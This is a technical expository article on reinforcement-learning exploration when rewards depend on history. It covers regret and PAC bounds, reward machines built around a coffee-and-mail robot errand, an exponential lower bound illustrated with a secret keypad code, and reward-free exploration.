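# Exploration in reinforcement learning when the reward depends on history

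## What a history-dependent reward is, and what exploration guarantees promise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. At first the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to explore, which means giving up reward that familiar actions would have earned. In 1998, Kearns and Singh gave the first algorithm with a proof that this loss stays polynomial in the size of the problem, and theorists have been tightening the bounds since. Nearly all of these bounds assume that the reward at each step depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Many ordinary tasks break that assumption. For example, a courier earns nothing by reaching the right door without the parcel, and whether the courier has the parcel depends on where the courier went earlier.

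### A robot that fetches coffee and mail

A robot moves on a grid 12 cells wide and 9 cells high, with 108 cells in total. At each step it observes its own cell and moves up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds unless the robot walks into a wall, in which case it stays where it is. The robot has to collect coffee and mail, in either order, and bring both to an office. It receives a reward of 1 when it arrives there with both, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The map is OfficeWorld, a standard test environment in this literature, and the task comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020).

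The current cell and action alone do not determine the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example history for an easier errand that involves only coffee. The robot starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back right, and then goes down twice to the office at (4,4), where it receives 1. If the robot skips the coffee machine and goes down twice from (4,6), it makes the same final move into the same cell but receives 0.

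The best action also depends on the past. At (4,6) the robot should go left on its first visit and down on its second, and a rule that assigns one action to each cell cannot do both. A rule that also used the step count could, but only because the robot's moves never fail. If the robot sometimes slipped, the step count would no longer determine what it was carrying. The same problem arises in the full errand at (4,5), just above the office, where going down is right if the robot has coffee and mail but wastes a step if it still lacks the mail.

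Whether a reward depends on history is partly determined by what the state records. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. That reward depends on history if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Adding an "open request" flag to the state removes the dependence. Much of what follows is about who adds such flags, how many the task needs, and how much harder they make learning.

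### Markov decision processes, regret and PAC guarantees

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of S states, a set of A actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average total reward it collects starting from state s. In an MDP, a policy that ignores the past can do as well as any policy that uses it, so the learner need only search among rules of the form "in this state, at this step, do that". The robot's errand, with cells as states, lacks this property.

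Bounds in the literature differ partly because authors define total reward over time in different ways. In the episodic setting, the agent acts for H steps and then starts again, for K episodes and $T = KH$ steps in total. In the discounted setting, a reward t steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. In the average-reward setting, the agent tries to maximise reward per step in a task that never restarts. A mistake can therefore leave the agent stuck in a bad region, so regret bounds in this setting involve the diameter D. This is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, under the policy that makes the trip fastest.

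Regret measures what learning costs while it goes on. For episodic tasks it is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}(s_k)-V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right),$$

where $s_k$ is the state in which episode k starts, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in it, and $V^*$ is the best achievable value. For continuing tasks the sum becomes T times the optimal average reward, minus the reward the agent actually collected. An agent that never learns has regret proportional to T. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as much experience halves it.

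A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee fixes an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ in advance. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define two versions. In best-policy identification, the agent explores, stops, and outputs a policy that must be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops. In the PAC-MDP version, the agent never stops, and its sample complexity is the total number of episodes in which its policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that number must stay below a polynomial in S, A, H, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

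Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, best-policy identification takes at least on the order of $(SAH^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ episodes when the transition probabilities are the same at every step, as they are on the robot's grid. When the probabilities may change from step to step, $H^3$ replaces $H^2$. Algorithms reach the $H^3$ rate up to logarithmic factors, according to Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. S is the factor that matters most for rewards that depend on history. Both lower bounds are linear in the number of states, so anything that adds states raises the minimum number of episodes needed in the worst case.

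A regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ also limits how many steps it takes for the average loss per step to fall below $\varepsilon$. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to derive a sample-complexity bound from their regret theorem. Converting a PAC bound into a regret bound tends to give a weaker result. They calculate that older PAC bounds whose sample complexity grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ yield regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best. Steier describes how Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill address this by bounding, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, the number of episodes that are more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal, and deriving a regret bound from that. A regret bound suits users who can accept occasional mistakes as long as they become rare, but someone who wants a certificate before deploying a policy needs a PAC bound.

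### Optimism and its standard proof

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent using undirected exploration, such as acting at random some of the time, can take exponentially long to learn. This is a concern for the robot's errand, where every reward is 0 until the robot has visited coffee, mail and office in a workable order. Until it completes the whole sequence by chance, it has nothing to improve on.

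The agent explores optimistically, acting as if whatever is still uncertain were as good as the data allow. Either this belief is roughly right and the agent does well, or it is wrong and the agent collects data that correct it. The usual proof that this works has four steps, which are easiest to follow in the simpler version of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the algorithm that Azar and colleagues analyse.

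1. **Estimate.** For each state-action pair, count the visits $N(s,a)$ and use the observed frequencies of next states as the estimate $\hat p(\cdot|s,a)$.

2. **Build confidence intervals.** Averages of n independent draws stray from their mean by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Future reward within an episode is at most H, so the error that $\hat p$ causes in the predicted value of a pair is at most about $H\sqrt{L/n}$, where L is a logarithm of S, A, T and $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ this holds for all pairs at all times.

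3. **Act on the most favourable model.** Work backwards from the last step of the episode, and give each pair the value
$$\min\{H,\; r(s,a)+\textstyle\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)V(s')+b(s,a)\},$$
where $V(s')$ is the optimistic value of the next state, computed just before, and the bonus $b(s,a)$ is at least as wide as the confidence interval. A pair the agent has never tried gets the maximum, H. Then follow the policy that looks best under these values. Since every bonus covers the possible error, the computed values are at least as high as the true optimal values. The regret of an episode is therefore no larger than the gap between the value the agent computed for its policy and the value that policy really has. Unrolling this gap step by step leaves, up to a constant and some smaller terms, the sum of the bonuses at the pairs the agent visited.

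4. **Sum the uncertainty over visits.** The n-th visit to a pair contributes about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Write $n_t$ for the number of visits so far, counting the present one, to the pair the agent is at in step t. Then
$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}=\sum_{s,a}\sum_{n=1}^{N(s,a)}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;2\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{N(s,a)}\;\le\;2\sqrt{SAT}.$$
The last inequality holds because the T visits are spread over SA pairs, and the sum of square roots is largest when the spread is even.

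Multiplying by the factor H from the intervals gives regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for large T, ignoring logarithms. The $\sqrt{T}$ comes entirely from the summing step, which requires only that uncertainty about a state-action pair shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after n visits.

Later work on history-dependent rewards mostly adapts three optimistic algorithms. UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, is for tasks that never restart. It plans in the most favourable MDP that its confidence regions allow, recomputes the plan whenever the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, and has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The sharper version of UCBVI bases each bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value, which lowers the regret for large $T$ to order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. R-Max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), treats every state-action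 pair as giving the maximal reward until the agent has tried it often enough to mark it "known", and it reaches near-optimal average reward in a polynomial number of steps.

### Where the history enters the proof

The estimating step pools all visits to a pair, which is valid only if they are draws from one fixed distribution. The robot's movements meet this condition, since going down from (4,5) leads to (4,4) whatever the robot did before. The average reward on entering the office, however, is the fraction of arrivals at which the robot had both items, and that fraction changes whenever the robot changes its policy. The confidence interval still narrows as visits accumulate, but around a number that depends on the robot's policies as well as the pair. Once the intervals are wrong, the computed values may no longer be optimistic.

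Azar and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function, and remark that extending their algorithm to unknown rewards poses no real difficulty. That is fair for an MDP, where the agent only has to estimate one more average for each state-action pair, but not when the reward depends on the whole past.

The model for this situation is the non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), which goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Its states, actions and transition probabilities are those of an MDP. Only the reward changes, from a function of the current state and action to a function of the history, the full sequence of environment states and actions so far. ("Environment state" here means what the agent observes of the world, such as the robot's cell.)

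Treating each history as a state turns any NMRDP into an MDP. The reward becomes Markovian and every theorem above applies, but the guarantees are useless because there are too many states and the robot never visits the same one twice within an episode. From a fixed starting cell, it has $4^n$ possible histories after n steps, or about a trillion after 20 steps. The learner needs a summary of the history that is small and still determines the reward.

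### Reward machines

A reward machine is such a summary in the form of a finite automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the formalism in a conference paper in 2018 and cleaned up the definition in the later journal version. It starts from a list of events, high-level facts that someone has decided are relevant to the task. In the example they are "coffee", "mail" and "office". A labelling function L assigns to each move the set of events that occur on it, called its label; most moves on the grid have the empty label. The machine itself has

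- a finite set of Q machine states, with a start state and possibly some terminal states,
- a transition rule $\delta(q,\sigma)$ for the next machine state, given the current one and the label $\sigma$,
- a reward rule $\rho(q,\sigma)$ for the number it outputs.

(This is what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. In their general version each machine state outputs a whole reward function over environment states and actions, which makes no difference to the example.)

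The machine for the errand has five states, named after what the robot has collected:

```
             coffee                  mail
        +------------->  COFFEE  -----------+
        |                                   v     office, reward 1
     NOTHING                              BOTH  -------------------> DONE
        |                                   ^
        +------------->   MAIL   -----------+
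              mail                  coffee
```

Any label without an arrow leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. If a robot visits the coffee machine, the office, the mail room and then the office again, the machine moves through COFFEE, COFFEE, BOTH and DONE, and only the second arrival at the office gives a reward. Every history in which the robot has coffee but no mail ends in the state COFFEE, so the state records only the part of the past that still matters for reward, not the route the robot took.

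Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if and only if the reward distinguishes histories by finitely many regular expressions, the patterns a finite automaton can recognise. A Markovian reward needs one machine state. No finite machine can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as when a robot is rewarded at the office only if it has visited the coffee machine and the mail room equally often. If the episode length is fixed, a machine can in principle express even these rewards, because there are finitely many histories and each could have its own state. The practical question in episodic tasks is therefore whether a small machine exists.

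### The product process

The product process has one state for each pair of an environment state and a machine state. For the robot, that makes $108 \times 5 = 540$ states, such as "cell (4,5), COFFEE", and 2,160 state-action pairs, compared with 432 for the grid alone.

The product is an ordinary MDP, and the proof takes a few lines. Let h be any history that ends in environment state s, and let q be the machine state after the machine has read h. Suppose the agent takes action a. By the chain rule of probability,

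$$\Pr(s',q'\mid h,a)=\Pr(s'\mid h,a)\cdot\Pr(q'\mid h,a,s').$$

The environment's transitions are Markovian, so the first factor is $p(s'|s,a)$. The machine is deterministic, so the second factor is 1 if $q'=\delta(q,L(s,a,s'))$ and 0 otherwise. Neither depends on h except through s and q. The reward $\rho(q,L(s,a,s'))$ does not either. Hence the pair (s,q), together with the action, determines the distribution of the next pair and the reward, which is the Markov property. $\square$

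Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other. Authors attach the labels in slightly different places, but the argument holds either way. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, let the automaton read the new environment state directly, while Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, label the current state and action.

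An agent that observes both parts of the pair can therefore run UCRL2, UCBVI or R-Max on the product and keep their guarantees, with SQ in place of S. For the robot, this multiplies the UCRL2 bound by 5, before counting any growth in the diameter, and the leading term of the UCBVI bound by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The sharp UCBVI rate holds only once T reaches $H^3S^3A$, a threshold that grows faster than either bound. With episodes of 100 steps, it is about $5\times10^{12}$ steps on the bare grid and $6\times10^{14}$ on the product, far more experience than a robot on a 108-cell map would realistically get. These bounds are best read as describing how the difficulty of learning scales with the size of the problem, since they do not predict how long learning will take on a particular grid.

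The factor of 5 also looks avoidable. Some of the 540 pairs never occur, because the robot cannot stand at the coffee machine in state NOTHING and DONE occurs only at an office. More importantly, the walls are in the same place whatever the robot is carrying. Trapasso and colleagues point out that an algorithm which treats each pair as an unrelated state learns the floor plan from scratch for every machine state. Most of the later regret and PAC proofs address how much of the factor Q a learner can avoid by sharing that knowledge across machine states.

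### From temporal logic to machines

Drawing automata by hand gets tedious. *Rewarding Behaviors* already contains an alternative, which is to attach rewards to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An algorithm then constructs the equivalent MDP. In the version that *Representing Rewards with PLTL* describes, the designer pairs formulas about the past with numbers, and the reward for a sequence of states is the sum of the numbers paired with the formulas it satisfies. The errand needs one pair, which assigns the number 1 to a formula that means roughly "at an office now, and earlier at the coffee machine and at the mail room".

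More recent work often uses linear temporal logic over finite traces, whose formulas describe a finite sequence from its beginning onwards. With F for "eventually", the errand is

$$F(\text{coffee}\wedge F\,\text{office})\;\wedge\;F(\text{mail}\wedge F\,\text{office}).$$

To compile the formula, read the events one at a time and after each one rewrite the formula as whatever remains to be satisfied. Equivalent remainders become a single machine state. Here there are five of them, and they are the five states drawn above:

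| Machine state | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|
| NOTHING | $F(\text{coffee}\wedge F\,\text{office})\wedge F(\text{mail}\wedge F\,\text{office})$ |
| COFFEE | $F(\text{mail}\wedge F\,\text{office})$ |
| MAIL | $F(\text{coffee}\wedge F\,\text{office})$ |
| BOTH | $F\,\text{office}$ |
| DONE | nothing (the formula is true) |

Adding a reward of 1 to the transition into DONE makes the automaton a reward machine. The translation works for every formula of this logic because each formula has only finitely many remainders that differ in meaning. However, even a short formula can have a great many distinct remainders and so produce a large automaton, and the bounds depend on the automaton's size Q.

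### Structure and visibility

Which guarantees survive depends on two questions: what structure does the reward have, and does the agent see the machine's state?

History-dependent rewards vary in how much structure they have. At one extreme, the reward is an arbitrary function of the history, and the only machine that represents it may be as large as the set of histories. At the other extreme is a small deterministic machine like the robot's. Variations in between include the probabilistic reward machine, whose next state is drawn at random, as when a door card needs several swipes. The more structure the designer can be sure of, the fewer separate facts the learner has to estimate.

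The product is an MDP only for an agent that observes both halves of the pair. Bourel and colleagues and Trapasso and colleagues both assume that the agent does, as if the robot had a display reading COFFEE or BOTH. This is a weaker assumption than knowing the machine, because the robot can count visits to pairs of cell and display without knowing which events change the display or which changes earn a reward. Without the display, the reward for entering the office is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the robot can observe. Trapasso and colleagues call that problem partially observable and put it outside their scope. The agent then has to work out from its own history what it needs to track. If the hidden automaton governs the transitions as well as the reward, the task is a regular decision process, and even the floor plan may depend on what the robot did earlier.

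## Proofs for unrestricted rewards: the reward is costly to learn, the dynamics are not

Suppose the reward can be any function of the history. The transitions are still those of an ordinary MDP, so the robot has only 432 state-action pairs to learn about, whatever its errand. But learning an arbitrary reward by trial takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the episode length H, whatever algorithm the agent uses. If the agent is instead given the reward as a written rule, a polynomial number of episodes is enough to prepare for it, and the agent can run them before it sees the rule.

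### Which steps of the standard proof fail

The optimistic proof starts from a model estimated from the visits to each state-action pair. As the coffee errand showed, these visits are still enough to estimate the transitions but not the reward, so the agent has to keep a separate average reward for each complete history. From a fixed starting state, there are $A^H$ histories if transitions are deterministic, and there can be as many as $S^{H-1}A^H$ if they are random.

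Requiring the confidence intervals to hold for all histories at once widens them by a factor of only about $\sqrt H$, because their width depends on the number of histories only through its logarithm, which is at most $H\log(SA)$. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) adapts UCBVI to an agent that receives a single success-or-failure label at the end of each episode. Its bonus for transition errors contains a term of this kind, $(SAH)^H$ inside a logarithm. The analysis requires new concentration lemmas for whole trajectories and adds extra factors of H and S to the regret.

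Planning is a bigger problem. The backward recursion gives each environment state one value at each step, but when the reward depends on history, what the agent can still earn from a state depends on how it got there, so the recursion has to run over histories. Chatterji and colleagues point out that computing the optimistic policy may then be intractable.

The summing step is where the statistical guarantee collapses. In an MDP, T visits share SA pairs, so the uncertainty about a typical pair soon shrinks. Here K episodes share $A^H$ histories, even with deterministic moves. If $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has produced the history of episode k, counting the present one, then

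$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\;\le\;2\sqrt{A^H K}.$$

When returns lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than K in K episodes, so this bound is empty until K exceeds $4A^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about 4.2 million episodes. (Chatterji and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that one formula with d unknown numbers scores every trajectory, so that each episode carries information about the others.)

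### A secret sequence of 20 actions

A failed proof might only mean that a better proof is missing. A small example shows that the difficulty is real.

A door has a keypad with two buttons, 0 and 1. Each episode consists of 20 presses. After the last press, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the presses match a secret code and 0 otherwise. The environment has only one state, so the agent knows the dynamics before it starts.

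There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible codes, and a failed attempt rules out only one. If all codes are equally likely, the agent can do no better than try them without repeating any. On average it needs about 524,000 episodes to open the door. Optimism doesn't help, because an optimistic agent values every untried code at 1 and every failed code at 0, and so carries out this same search.

With a display that shows how many presses have been right so far, or FAILED after the first wrong one, the agent sees the state of a reward machine with 22 states: the counts 0 to 19, OPEN and FAILED. An agent that understands the display can press 0 at the first position it has not yet worked out. If the count goes up, 0 was right, and the agent moves on to the next position in the same episode. If the display changes to FAILED, the code has a 1 there, and the agent uses that from the next episode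 on. Each failed episode settles one position, so there can be at most 20 failures and the door opens by the 21st episode. For a random code, this takes 11 episodes on average.

Both versions have the same machine. Such a machine must exist by the criterion of Toro Icarte and colleagues, because a single fixed string is a regular expression, and it has only 22 states, compared with a million possible codes. Knowing that the reward comes from a 22-state machine does not help the agent without the display, because each code has a different 22-state machine and the agent still has to find out which one it faces. The versions differ in how fast the agent gets information about the code, which contains 20 bits. The first blind attempt gives the agent about 0.00002 of a bit on average, while the display gives it a full bit each time it tests a new position.

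Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for offline learning, where the agent gets a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything itself. In their "all-success" task, each step succeeds or fails depending on the state and action, and the episode earns 1 only if every step succeeds. The keypad is the case where success means pressing the right button. They show that bringing the expected loss below 1/8 takes at least $2^{H-2}$ recorded episodes in the worst case, or 262,144 when H is 20. This holds even if the data contain each correct action at least half as often as an optimal agent would take it. Such coverage of single steps is a standard requirement in offline learning, but it helps little here, because data in which every press is right half of the time contain the full code only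 about once in a million episodes. If the data also record which steps succeeded, which is the information the display provides, Ren and Xie note that the usual value functions and Bellman equations are available again.

Learning can also be hard when episodes are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with only two steps, known transitions and a reward function with d parameters. An agent that sees only the total reward at the end of each episode needs a number of samples exponential in d, while one that sees the reward of each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The reward is Markovian, a sum over the two steps, and the agents differ only in the feedback they get. The setting differs from the keypad, but in both cases learning takes many samples because intermediate signals are missing.

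### A lower bound for every algorithm

One attempt is enough to rule out a code on the keypad, because a wrong code always earns 0. When rewards are noisy, the agent needs more attempts per code, and the general argument for how many uses the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem without states. In each round the agent picks one of N arms and receives a random reward whose mean depends only on the arm. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proves a lower bound for ordinary MDPs by building an MDP in which choosing an action in one particular state amounts to pulling an arm. With an unrestricted reward, a whole action sequence can be an arm.

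Suppose the environment still has a single state, but the agent now has A actions, so there are $N=A^H$ possible action sequences. Each episode ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is $1/2+2\varepsilon$ for one special sequence and $1/2$ for every other. Before the reward arrives, the agent can predict everything it observes, so it loses nothing by choosing all H actions in advance. Each episode is then equivalent to one pull of an arm in an N-armed bandit. After K episodes the agent names a sequence, and only the special one has an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

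1. First run the agent in a world where no sequence is special. It has K episodes to spread over N sequences, so fewer than a third of the sequences receive more than $3K/N$ attempts on average. Likewise, the agent names fewer than a third of them with probability above $3/N$. Some sequence x is therefore in neither group.

2. Now make x special. Only the attempts at x look any different, and each one is weak evidence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two coins, a measure of how well one toss tells them apart, is about $8\varepsilon^2$. Pinsker's inequality converts divergence into a limit on how much the probability of any event can change, and gives
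$$\Pr(\text{agent names } x)\;\le\;\frac{3}{N}+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{3K}{N}}.$$

3. When N is large, the right-hand side reaches $1/2$ only if K is at least about $N/(48\varepsilon^2)$.

So any algorithm needs at least about $A^H/(48\varepsilon^2)$ episodes to find a nearly optimal policy for every history-dependent reward, even if it only has to succeed with probability one half. With two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about two million episodes. The bound grows exponentially in H, whereas the lower bound for ordinary MDPs by Darwiche Domingues and colleagues grows linearly in A and polynomially in H.

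Choosing $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{A^H/K}$ turns the same argument into a regret bound. When $K > A^H$, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{A^H K}$ for some reward. The summing step above gave the same rate, so it was not loose. In the one-state problem, a bandit algorithm that treats each sequence as an arm achieves this rate up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better without some assumption about the reward.

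### A simulation lemma that does not need values for states

None of this touches the transitions. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, show that a good model of the transitions is enough to predict the return of any policy under any history-dependent reward. (The main subject of their paper is UCBVI-PRM, an optimistic algorithm for probabilistic reward machines with a visible state.)

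Lin and Zhang use a simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a predicted return when the model behind it is slightly wrong. The usual lemma compares, at each step, the average value of the next state under the true and estimated probabilities. This requires the value to depend only on the state, but when rewards depend on history, it can also depend on how the state was reached. Their version therefore works with whole trajectories.

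Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the true environment, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in a model with the same reward but with transition probabilities $\hat p$. Let G be the largest return that any history can earn, and let $\mu^\pi_m(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ takes action a in state s at step m of the true environment. Then for every policy, including those that use the full history,

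$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\;\le\;G\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi_m(s,a)\sum_{s'}\left|\hat p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\right|.$$

The proof goes as follows.

1. The expected return is a sum over trajectories $\eta$ of the return $F(\eta)$ times the probability of $\eta$. Both environments have the same F, and F is never larger than G. The gap in returns is therefore at most G times $\sum_\eta|\hat P(\eta)-P(\eta)|$. From here on the reward plays no part, which is why its form does not matter.

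2. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. The policy's choices are the same in both environments, even if they depend on the whole past, so only the products of transition probabilities differ.

3. Change the true product into the estimated one a factor at a time. This writes the difference as a sum of H terms. In term m, the factors before step m come from p, the factors after it come from $\hat p$, and step m itself contributes $\hat p(s_{m+1}|s_m,a_m)-p(s_{m+1}|s_m,a_m)$.

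4. In each term, sum over everything that can happen after step m. Those probabilities add up to 1 and disappear. Then sum over everything that can have happened before, which leaves $\mu^\pi_m(s_m,a_m)$. $\square$

Suppose that for each state-action pair, the estimated next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.0005 in total. Then in a 20-step task with returns between 0 and 1, the predicted return of every policy is within $20\times0.0005=0.01$ of the truth. To get this accuracy, the robot has to estimate only one set of next-state probabilities per state-action pair, however many histories there are.

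The right-hand side of the lemma depends only on how often the policy visits each state-action pair at each step. For any history-dependent policy, there is a Markovian policy that visits each pair at each step as often as the original does. In each state at each step, it picks actions at random with the same frequencies as the original policy. An agent can therefore gather data for history-dependent tasks while following policies that ignore history.

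### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent first interacts with the environment without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy from the data it already has. Lin and Zhang take over an exploration procedure that Jin and colleagues designed in 2020 for Markovian rewards. It works like this:

1. For each environment state s, invent a reward that is 1 in s and 0 everywhere else. Run a standard regret-minimising algorithm for MDPs on it for a fixed number of episodes (Lin and Zhang use one called EULER). This produces policies that reach s about as often as possible. Change them so that they act at random once they are in s, and add them to a pool.

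2. For N further episodes, draw a policy at random from the pool, follow it, and record the trajectory.

3. Estimate $\hat p$ from the transition counts in the recorded trajectories.

4. When the reward arrives, pass $\hat p$ and the reward to a planner, which returns a policy.

In the first step, the robot practices reaching each of the grid's 108 cells separately. Some states may be so hard to reach that no amount of practice gives much data about them. A state is significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\varepsilon/(8SG)$. The analysis sets aside the other states, which together add at most $\varepsilon/4$ to the error in the simulation lemma because no policy visits them often. For significant states, the recorded data contain each state-action pair at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as any policy could produce it.

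Lin and Zhang prove that, with high probability, the predicted return of every policy is then within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true return. Suppose the planner's policy is within $\alpha$ of the best one in the estimated model. Going from the true optimum to the model costs $\varepsilon/2$, the planner loses $\alpha$, and going back costs another $\varepsilon/2$, so the policy is within $\varepsilon+\alpha$ of optimal. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

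$$\frac{S^5A^3H^2G^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^4G}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term accounts for the practice runs and matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The same data works for every reward, so the agent does not have to explore again when the designer changes the reward.

Not all of the large powers of S and A seem necessary. In the appendix, estimating the transition probabilities accurately enough takes only $S^3A^2H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The remaining factor of $S^2A$ comes from a separate condition, which ensures that the agent visits each significant pair about as often as expected. Lin and Zhang derive this condition from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. With a sharper inequality for counts, the number of episodes the condition requires would probably grow only as $1/\varepsilon$.

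For the robot, with 100-step episodes, $G=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term is about $10^{18}$ episodes before constants. That is more than any robot will run, but far fewer than the roughly $10^{60}$ possible action sequences. On this grid, the polynomial $S^5A^3H^2$ is larger than $A^H$ until episodes reach about 25 steps, so for shorter episodes the exploration theorem's bound is no better than the bound for brute force.

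### Where the exponential cost goes

The lower bound of exponentially many episodes applies when an agent can find out about an arbitrary reward only by earning it. Lin and Zhang's theorem, which covers arbitrary rewards with polynomially many episodes, does not contradict this because it is about reward-free exploration, where the agent is given the full reward after exploring. On the keypad, the dynamics are already known, so exploration would take no episodes, and the designer would then tell the agent the code.

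In some intermediate cases, the designer can narrow the reward down to $M$ candidates, with returns between 0 and 1. The agent can then compute a policy for each candidate and test them all, which takes on the order of $M\log M/\varepsilon^2$ extra episodes. This is practical for a dozen possible errands but not for the keypad's million codes.

Lin and Zhang argue that it is realistic to assume someone supplies the reward, because human experts write the reward function in most applications anyway. This seems fair for a task specified by a formula or a reward machine, but much less so when the reward is a person's verdict on whether an episode went well. The person can label episodes but cannot write down the rule behind the labels, so the agent must still learn the reward by trial.

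The theorem also assumes a planner, which is a strong assumption for unrestricted rewards. By Lin and Zhang's definition, the planner must return a policy within $\alpha$ of optimal for any NMRDP. The work this takes depends on how the reward is represented. If the keypad's reward is given as a black box, a program that accepts a sequence and returns 0 or 1, the planner has to try up to a million sequences on it. This search is easier to do on a computer than in the environment, but it still takes time exponential in H.

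Planning can be hard even when the reward is given as a readable rule. For example, the rule can be a logical formula with H yes-or-no variables. The agent sets variable m at step m, and at the end it earns 1 if its choices make the formula true. This reward is easy to write down and quick to evaluate, and there is again only one environment state. But any planner accurate to within less than $1/2$ could be used to decide whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no planner can reach this accuracy for all such rewards in polynomial time.

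When the reward has a small machine, the planner can work backwards through the product process and find an exactly optimal policy for the estimated model, so $\alpha$ is 0. In the coffee-and-mail errand, the product has 2,160 state-action pairs, so planning 100 steps ahead takes 216,000 updates, which a laptop finishes almost at once. The formula task also has a machine, but it may need exponentially many states to track which choices the agent has made.

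Lin and Zhang mention another favourable case, submodular rewards, which have diminishing returns. Their patrol robot could be an example. If its score is the area it has covered, a new zone adds less the more it overlaps with zones already covered. The score depends on the whole route, and a machine that tracked every visited zone would be enormous, but approximate planning methods with guarantees exist for rewards of this type.

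An agent that explores first also plans only once per task. The optimistic algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues must solve a planning problem over history-dependent policies before every episode after the first. Their efficient version needs further assumptions, and its regret grows faster with the number of episodes.

### How much more history-dependent rewards cost to prepare for

For Markovian rewards, theorists have nearly settled how many episodes reward-free exploration needs. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a lower bound of order $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when transition probabilities may change from step to step. Its algorithm matches that rate up to logarithmic factors, as earlier algorithms did. When the probabilities stay the same, as in Lin and Zhang's setting, the known lower bound is $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$.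 Ridel and Cohen also study reward-agnostic exploration, in which the reward comes from a polynomial-size list that the designer fixes beforehand.

| Reward that arrives after exploration | Episodes (leading term, up to logarithms) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian, from a fixed list | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Ridel and Cohen |
| Any Markovian reward | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Ridel and Cohen |
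| Any history-dependent reward | $S^5A^3H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Lin and Zhang |

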